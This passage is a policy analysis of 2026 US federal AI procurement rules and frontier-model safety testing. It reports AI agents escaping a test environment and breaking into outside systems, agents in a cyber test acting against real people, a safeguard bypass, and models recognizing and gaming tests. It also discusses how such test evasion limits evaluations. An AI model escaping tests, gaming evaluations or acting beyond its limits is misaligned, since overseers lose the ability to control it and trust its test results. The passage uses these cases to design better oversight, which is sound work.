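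Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, connected the draft to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), she argued that companies would have to disable safeguards they thought necessary, for a government that interprets the law loosely when it wants to spy on people. Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the license in its letter *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

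Sellers also disliked the license. The June draft withdrew it, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had commented alongside EFF, welcomed the change, as did the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, in its *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026). Privacy groups and contractors had both asked for the withdrawal, so it can't be credited to either alone.

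The final clause still overrides a seller's conflicting policies and click-through terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A usage policy could not, for example, prevent the government from testing the model. But the clause has no "any lawful use" term, so ordinary limits on use probably don't conflict with it, which would let a company sell to civilian agencies with restrictions like the two that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over. On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, offering agencies 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

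### From neutrality to factual answers

The March draft copied the White House's two unbiased-AI principles almost word for word, including the ban on building in partisan judgments. It required the contractor to make "commercial efforts" to meet them and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. GSA's June draft dropped the example but made the duty stricter. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* found the second draft tougher than the first only on this subject.

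Almost everyone objected to the requirements. EPIC, EFF and two other groups called them ill-defined and asked GSA to remove them. The Business Software Alliance (2026) called the principles infeasible. A coalition of federal contractors pointed out that a firm that only operates someone else's model cannot guarantee that the model is neutral.

GSA then removed the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of the principles. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions, prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said the earlier requirement was unworkable both technically and contractually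 (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

The new duty is easier to apply but narrower than it looks. A contractor does not clearly breach it by supplying a model that will write critical speeches about only one party's senators, because a request for a speech does not seek factual information. The wording also fits poorly when the contractor is a reseller, which can configure a model but did not design or train it. Because the contractor is the grammatical subject of the whole sentence, it is unclear whether acknowledging uncertainty is an absolute duty or another that requires only reasonable efforts.

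OMB still requires both principles in contracts for language models, so an agency that relies on GSA's clause alone may have to add its own neutrality term, as the Energy Department has done. GSA's clause no longer lists the principles, but it still lets the government ask for documents on how the seller tests for compliance with them.

The clause also lets the government evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase McSherry said she could not interpret. She feared that officials could use it to reject a company over content they decided to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the duty to give factual answers could also be interpreted broadly to pressure a vendor, but he considered the final version much less open to political use than the earlier ones. His assessment seems right, although the remaining risk comes more from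 the government's freedom to suspend a model than from the wording of the duty.

### Data, open models and subcontractors

Most of the text in every version concerns data. The March draft gave the government ownership of prompts, answers and custom work, barred sellers from training on them and limited human review to what was strictly necessary. Sellers worried that these terms could cover their own material, so GSA added protection for "Background Data" that existed before the contract or that the seller developed independently of it.

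It was harder to settle who owns the technical records that a service produces as it runs. The March draft let sellers keep records such as token counts only if these contained no "government usage context", a phrase it did not define. A log showing that an agency's investigators had asked about one company 400 times in a week would reveal their interest in that company, even though it contained none of their prompts. At GSA's July listening session, Tillipman proposed asking whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from many records together. The final definition uses nearly the same tests, which is the clearest case of one person's comment shaping the text.

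Large technology firms had the most effect on the rules for open models, which anyone can download. The March draft banned all foreign AI, including components. The June draft replaced this with a preference for American models and a ban on components under the control of adversary governments, but its flow-down terms still applied to a model's developer. Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir opposed this. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It said a publisher that never receives government data could not meet the terms, so the clause would exclude open models from federal contracts.

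Under the final text, contractors impose the clause only on subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for something close to this, and the Professional Services Council and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) had made similar objections. Contractors also don't have to pass the limits on foreign control down to developers of "fully open" models, who publish the weights, code and training data. The exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published, which include most well-known open models. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can search published training data for planted material, but the data sets are so large that the search may find little.

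Palantir got much less of what it wanted. It had urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that holding a platform company responsible for how another firm's model behaves was "irrational". The prime contractor remains responsible and must use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, document what it did and report material violations to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

The chatbot company in the earlier benefits example rents its model from a developer. If the developer processes applicants' questions on its own computers, it would be a subcontractor, and the chatbot company would have to persuade it to accept the clause. If the chatbot company instead ran an open model on its own servers, the model's publisher would see no data and have no obligations under the clause, but the chatbot company would be solely responsible for the model.

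### Which terms an agency can test

The government may run automated tests at any time for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". The March draft specified testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which is useful because filters and standing instructions can make a deployed chatbot behave differently from the model its developer tested.

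| Term | What an agency can check itself | Where it depends on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Score replies to questions with known answers | Whether the seller's efforts were reasonable |
| Admitting uncertainty | Ask questions that have no settled answer | The same |
| "Unsolicited ideological content" | Little, until someone defines it | The same |
| No training on government data | Plant invented phrases and see whether later models repeat them | Nearly everything, since finding no phrase proves little |
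| Vetting of subcontractors | Read the files | Whether the files are accurate |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Rerun the same tests regularly | What the seller measured, and when it knew |

A test score alone can't prove that a seller met or breached the factual-answers duty, which requires reasonable efforts. A seller whose model gets 70% of an agency's questions right may still comply if it can show that it made those efforts. The tests matter mainly because of the agency's right to suspend use of the model. In September GSA removed the wording that tied suspension to unresolved performance issues, so an agency can stop using a model after a bad score without showing that anyone broke the contract.

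Sellers may not know what the tests contain. The March draft treated the benchmarks as government data and did not require the government to disclose them. The Association for Competitive Technology wanted the government to describe the benchmarks when it signs a contract, and feared that it could otherwise terminate contracts arbitrarily. Secrecy keeps sellers from training their models to the test, but a seller that knows nothing about the test cannot tell what standard it has agreed to meet. An agency could publish the subjects, a few sample questions and the passing score, and keep the rest secret.

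The money at stake is modest. If an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause, the seller's share of removal costs can't exceed $500,000. For a 42-cent order like Grok's, the cap would be about ten cents.

### Seven days to report weaker guardrails

The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any "material change that materially increases" bias, decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes answers less accurate. Developers change their products constantly, so obeying this term takes a good deal of engineering. A developer would need to:

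- log every change that can affect behavior, including new weights, standing instructions, filters and the rules that route a question to one model or another;
- run the same tests before and after each change, covering harmful requests, paired political prompts and factual questions;
- decide in advance how large a drop is "material";
- know which federal customers use which version, and who must notify them.

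The tests need not be expensive. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful test requests before an update and 97% afterward, so three times as many get through. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 770 requests for each version, which a computer can run in minutes. With only 100 requests per version, the developer would expect one failure before the update and three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

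Deciding which changes count is harder. Developers often adjust a model so that it stops refusing harmless questions, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. This loosens a behavioral constraint, and it is unclear whether GSA wants such changes reported. The double test of materiality also gives sellers room to argue. A one-line edit to a chatbot's standing instructions can change its behavior a lot, but a seller could claim that such a small edit was not a "material change".

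The most serious weakness is that the seven-day reporting deadline may run from when the contractor identifies a change, as it did in the March draft. If officials read the final clause this way, a developer that never tests its safeguards will have nothing to report and will look better than a careful one that reports often. GSA could fix this by requiring sellers to run specified tests after each update. The notice may also arrive a week after the public has begun using the weaker version. The Energy Department's clause is better on this point because it requires a warning before the change.

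GSA partly compensates by giving agencies a separate right to try out replacement models. The March draft asked sellers to make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days, and a minor version for 15. An agency could use that time to test both versions with its own questions. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) finds the same combination of notice, access to the successor and buyer-run tests in the final clause and recommends that private companies copy it.

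### A clause for GSA or for the whole government

Palantir also argued that GSA has no authority to make a government-wide rule. Alston & Bird notes that the clause formally applies only to GSA's own contracting but is meant for contracts that agencies across the government use. Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports companies' warnings that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts to avoid the terms. A seller could then face a different clause at each agency, and an agency with little AI expertise might end up with no clause.

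A single rule from the FAR Council would close that route. In late October, industry and legal experts urged the council to set standards for AI in federal procurement (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, 2026). The report highlighted the lack of any acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, a separate problem from how the models they buy behave.

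A government-wide rule could also reopen the question of refusals, because the Secretary of Defense sits on the FAR Council and wants "any lawful use" in every AI contract his department signs. Civil-liberties groups and sellers persuaded GSA to withdraw the license, but those that want uniform terms might see it return under such a rule.

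## Safety tests for frontier models as a condition of sale, 2026

GSA's clause gives agencies the right to test a language model, but few agencies have the staff or equipment to do it well. The main federal testers of *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models of their time, work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers have voluntarily let them examine models since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a large role in this testing, and over the summer it became less voluntary.

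No published federal rule makes a safety test a condition of selling a model to an agency. One advocacy group has proposed such a rule, and Tillipman expects agencies to arrive at one without a new law. Testers could then learn what a model can do and whether its seller reports problems, but much less about whether the model will behave as its buyer wants.

### What CAISI tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It and its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other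 agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which makes sense for testing what a hacker could do after getting past them. But an agency buys the model with its safeguards on and adds its own instructions and tools. The agency can therefore learn a good deal from a CAISI evaluation about how much harm a malicious user could do with the model, but little about how the purchased product will treat an applicant for benefits.

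NIST has begun work that is closer to what a buyer needs. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a program that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. If developers cannot train on that data, the scores will be more informative than those from public benchmarks. But a model can perform well and still overstep its instructions.

### The June 2026 order

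In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold.

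Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. Tillipman recounts that the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and technology executives objected by phone. Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later. He added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

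The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so asking for its results would not be an alignment requirement even if every agency did it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as encoding human values in a model, toward AI security, meaning protection from threats such as cyberattacks. It also points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if large developers stay out or 30 days is too short.

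Buyers also lost a source of public information. A week after the signing, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though its testing continued.

### A voluntary scheme with penalties

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

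The government imposed the controls because of a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, found software vulnerabilities with it and produced code to exploit them. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests found less capable models could do the same, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after almost 20 days. In return, Anthropic promised the government access to future models before release, fast reports of new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It also added a filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, which CAISI judged "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back and gave no criteria for doing so.

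Other developers had watched this happen. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad release on July 8. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models. Think tanks with different politics reached similar conclusions. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of advance approval. Just Security notes that a mandatory permit system would need authority from a statute, and the order cites none.

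The administration finished the framework by August 3, two days after its deadline, and gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later that month that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all models but did not name the companies taking part. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and the government released 132 pages that disclosed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October the text was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered.

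The summer's events strengthen the case for a purchasing rule in one respect. A published condition of sale would at least let developers read the requirements in advance, whereas Anthropic had only a letter and 90 minutes.

### Three routes to a condition of sale

Tillipman describes three ways voluntary testing could become a requirement for federal suppliers. The most open is a statute telling agencies to buy only tested models, as Congress has told them to buy accessible software. Sellers would have a fixed text to follow, and a later president could not withdraw it.

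The president could also act through the purchasing rules. An executive order leads to an OMB memo, then to changes in the FAR or deviations from it, and then to contract clauses. The rules on ideological neutrality went this way, from Trump's order to the Energy Department's clause, in less than ten months.

Safety tests can also become a condition of sale without a government-wide rule. A program office can give extra points to bidders whose model has been through the federal testing process. A contracting officer can count participation when deciding whether a firm is responsible enough to get the contract. A main contractor worried about its own liability can require testing from the developer whose model it rents. Each decision is small, and outsiders would have to read thousands of solicitations to see the pattern.

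Tillipman stresses that the "covered" label is a warning about risk, not a seal of approval. But a firm that has cooperated can mention its cooperation in a bid, which will reassure an official who fears choosing the model behind the next cyber incident. The order also gives covered models a route to customers, because it tells the government's cybersecurity agency to help other agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

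Her prediction is plausible and rests on the precedent of FedRAMP and CMMC, the cloud and contractor security programs that began as policy and became conditions of sale. Suppliers could read those programs' requirements, but agencies cannot put a classified threshold in an open solicitation, so they would probably ask whether the developer took part in testing, not how the model scored. Participation is easy to check, but requiring it rewards cooperation with the government more than it rewards safety.

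### A proposal to review contractors

Three weeks before Trump signed the order, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to him with a more direct plan. The group wanted the government to award contracts only to developers that had completed a pre-release evaluation based on methods from NIST and CAISI and had received "a greenlight for release".

The rule would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group preferred to set thresholds by company because a model's abilities also depend on the tools and computing power around it, so a threshold based on the model alone soon goes out of date. Reviewers would start with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The group listed further subjects to consider,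 including deception and attempts to undermine human oversight. Covering those would bring the review much closer to AI alignment than Trump's order did.

It also asked for incident reports on models whether or not they were on sale, GAO audits, and a public catalog of test methods and findings. Reviewers from an agency in a lawsuit or contract dispute with a developer would have to step aside. In August the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposed a statute that would cover only a handful of large developers and expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

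The weak point in the May proposal is the "greenlight for release", which would govern whether a developer may release a model to anyone, whereas an ordinary floor covers the product that the agency buys. A company that earned 2% of its revenue from federal contracts would need federal approval before it could serve its other customers, unless it gave up the contracts. That looks more like a license than a purchase term, and courts would probably ask what legal authority supported it. A rule that the government will not buy an untested model would be easier to defend and would still push large developers toward testing.

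The letter also does not specify what a model must do to pass. A contract needs a way to grade the results, and deception and attempts to escape oversight are much harder to grade than skill at hacking.

### One requirement, written out

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its chatbot with an agent, a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The agent updates applicants' files a million times a year, and in 2% of those updates, or 20,000, it meets an obstacle such as a locked record or a missing document.

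What it does next matters a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had instructed them to. An agency that wanted to guard against a small version of this could write the following clause, which is an invented example and not the text of any real contract:

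1. **Behavior.** The agent may change only the records named in its task and may use only the tools on the agency's list. If it cannot finish within those limits, it must stop and refer the case to a caseworker. An attempt to get around a limit is a failure even if it does not succeed.
2. **Test.** Before acceptance, an outside evaluator, whom the agency chooses and pays, gives the agent 3,000 tasks. Each is a different realistic case that the seller has not seen, and each contains an obstacle that the agent can get past only by breaking a limit. The evaluator uses the same model version, instructions, filters and tools as the agency's staff will use.
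3. **Threshold.** The agency accepts the agent only if the evaluator finds no failures.
4. **Evidence.** The seller provides a complete log of the agent's actions. It also discloses every failure of this kind that it has found in its own tests during the past year. The agency keeps the logs, the tasks and the evaluator's report.
5. **Notice of changes.** The seller gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, instructions, filters or tools, and keeps the old version running until the evaluator has repeated the test. It may install an urgent security fix at once if it tells the agency the same day.
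6. **Remedy.** The agency may switch the agent off at any time. The seller reports each failure in use within 72 hours of finding it and corrects it at no charge. If the agent fails more than 20 times in a year, the agency may end the contract for default.

The clause covers the agent's actions but not its reasons for them. GSA's clause requires "reasonable efforts", so a seller can argue that its efforts were reasonable. Here, compliance depends on whether a log contains a forbidden action, regardless of the seller's efforts. The seller would probably charge for accepting that risk or ask for a cap on its liability.

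The threshold determines the number in the remedy. One failure per 1,000 obstacles means 20 failures a year if the model meets 20,000 obstacles, so an agency that sets this standard has agreed to tolerate some failures. The agency should also block forbidden actions with ordinary access controls, which do not depend on the model's behavior.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The arithmetic is the same as for the drones described earlier. An agent that breaks a limit at least once in 1,000 tasks on average has at most a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 independent tasks without a failure. A clean record on 3,000 such tasks therefore shows with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the failure rate that a clean record rules out.

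The same test can also reject good products. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks fails a tenth as often as the clause allows, but has only a 74% chance of passing. A seller that wants a 95% chance of passing needs an agent that fails about once in 58,000 tasks. If the agency runs more tasks and allows a failure or two, it can pass more good products without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

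| Test plan | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tasks, no failures | 5% | 74% |
| 4,750 tasks, at most one failure | 5% | 92% |
| 6,300 tasks, at most two failures | 5% | 97% |

The agency has to choose the plan in advance. If it starts with 3,000 tasks and adds more only after a failure, a bad agent gets a second chance to pass, so the 5% figure no longer holds.

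The arithmetic also depends on the tasks being independent. An evaluator short of time might write 30 situations and make 100 small variations of each. If the agent always acted the same way in every variation of a situation, the test would give only 30 separate results, enough to show a failure rate below about 9.5%. Real results would fall between that and full independence. With a modest correlation of 0.1 among the variations, a standard formula from survey statistics, 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1), gives the equivalent of about 275 independent tasks. That supports a failure rate below about 1.1%, a limit eleven times the target.

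The test tasks must also resemble real ones. Suppose the agent gets a perfect score on existing forms, and then a change in the law brings in new ones. If the new forms account for a tenth of the obstacles the agent meets, and it breaks a limit on 5% of them, its overall violation rate is at least 0.5%, five times the target, even though its original score was accurate when recorded.

People who want the agent to fail are harder to test for because they do not choose tasks at random. If 1% of attempts got past Anthropic's filter and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 3,000 tasks do not measure this risk, so an agency that expects attacks also needs a test in which skilled people try to break the agent.

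The test also assumes that the agent acts the same way in a test as it does at work. If the agent can recognize tests and behaves better in them, it will almost certainly have a clean record whatever its failure rate in use, and running three million trials instead of three thousand would not help. Building tests from the agency's old cases makes them harder to recognize. Checking the logs of real work helps more, which is why the clause's remedy depends on failures in use as well as on the first test.

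Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limitations of the company's safety case, including that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the related point that it is hard to tell from the alignment benchmarks companies publish whether training improved a model's behavior or taught it to score well on the benchmark.

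### What outside evaluators can establish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published two reviews of that risk report, which show fairly well how much an outside reviewer can establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

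METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could know.

The November review covered a different subject, the automation of AI research, and METR had much better access, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential details from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic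 had done so. The two reviews' subjects differ too much for a clean comparison, but the closer look produced a more specific disagreement.

Evaluators can say with some confidence that a model cannot yet do a particular kind of harm, but they cannot yet show that a capable model would refrain from it. Evidence that a model lacks a capability goes out of date as models improve, so a contract that relies on it should require a new assessment for each major version. Oversight of models in use is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

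### Terms an agency can check

An agency can write a useful contract without settling these scientific questions. It can ask for things a contracting officer can verify and keep the right to act when something goes wrong.

| Term | How the agency can check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator may test the deployed system and see its logs | The evaluator tries to log in and run tests | The seller restricts access to the information that matters most |
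| The seller reports incidents within a set time | Compare its reports with the agency's own logs | Incidents at other customers stay hidden |
| The seller does not change the version without notice | Compare a digital fingerprint of the model file, or repeat fixed prompts if the seller hosts the model | Repeated prompts miss small changes |
| The agency may stop the system | Hold a drill and time it | Staff can no longer do the work without the system |
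| The model has good intentions | No accepted test | Good test results fit a well-meaning model and one that recognizes tests |
| The model will never deceive anyone | One proven deception disproves it | No number of honest answers proves it |

The last two terms are harmful if officials take a seller's signature as evidence and test less because of it. They would also be nearly impossible to enforce, because the agency would have to prove what was happening inside a model that its own developer does not fully understand. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and an agency that accepts a promise of good intentions is relying on that faith.

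The right to stop deserves more attention. Every customer of Fable 5 lost the model in one evening in June, and neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department had consulted them. An agency that had practiced working without its model would have managed. Spencer Fane advises buyers to require tested backup systems and the right to switch to a competitor's model. It also suggests that sellers promise to report escapes from test environments. This is a good contract term because each escape has a date and a log.

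The firm also suggests that sellers warrant that a model has never shown uncontrolled behavior in testing, a weaker idea because it favors sellers that test very little. The sample clause instead calls for a list of past failures, so that sellers can answer honestly without automatically losing the contract.

### Who would hold the power to pass or fail a model

Whoever controls a test that companies must pass to sell their models has power, which the government and developers could both misuse. Trump told officials to design the voluntary framework together with developers, and CAISI depends on their cooperation for early access to models. Testers in that position may hesitate to fail a large company. A company that pays for its own review and can veto publication has even more direct influence, although METR says Anthropic did not use it. The agency should therefore choose and pay the evaluator,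 as in the sample clause.

The opposite danger is that officials use the test to punish a company they dislike. The NSA's director had the authority to decide which of Anthropic's models were "covered" while the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, was still in court with the company over the supply chain label. The recusal rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would have barred the NSA's reviewers from reviewing Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets one party's national committee have an advanced model before an election and keeps it from the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but with a secret framework, the public might not find out.

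The test questions should stay secret, since sellers could otherwise train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But Tillipman objects that the threshold, the designation and any way to challenge it are hidden too. A losing bidder can challenge the terms of a solicitation, but probably not a classified benchmark behind them. She proposes that CAISI publish the standard and the method, let accredited private evaluators run tests under them, and keep the NSA's knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. The sample clause takes the same approach on a small scale, with a public threshold and tasks that only the evaluator sees.

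Her plan needs evaluators, who are scarce. CAISI has done 40 evaluations since 2024, or roughly two a month, and five developers that update their models constantly could easily ask for more. The Congressional Research Service could not tell what resources agencies would have for the benchmarking work. Testing can also go wrong. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the test, and it paused its riskiest evaluations. It could resume most of its testing only around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any sale that depended on those tests would have been delayed.

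This is a strong reason not to require a central evaluation for every purchase. Agencies could reserve it for frontier models that will act on their own or affect people's rights, and use simpler checks for a program that drafts emails.

### Small firms and models that agencies never buy

Testing has a high fixed cost, as small defense suppliers found with CMMC. Reviewing 3,000 logs at ten minutes each takes a person 500 hours, or $75,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That is under 4% of a $2 million contract but 75% of a $100,000 one. Software can do most of the first reading, but someone still has to write 3,000 different cases.

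The size thresholds in the May proposal would protect small developers, and small firms that build on a large company's model could rely on that company's evaluation. Those firms' products would still need their own test, because a model that behaves well in a general evaluation may not behave well with different tools. If an agency pays for this test, the seller does not have to, and several agencies with similar needs could share one set of test cases.

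A small firm can adapt a powerful open model for very little money and may weaken its safeguards in the process. Because of its thresholds, the proposal's company-based rule would not cover that firm, but a clause about the product's behavior would.

Purchasing rules have the least influence over models that developers build for other customers or for themselves. A developer could sell federal agencies a carefully configured version and everyone else a looser one, or decline federal work if the terms cost more than the contracts bring in. Some of the most serious incidents may also involve models that are not for sale. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype, so no condition of sale would have applied to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same point in May, after unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos, and therefore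 asked for incident reports on unreleased models. The government could require such reports by contract from developers that sell to it, but Congress would have to require them from the rest.
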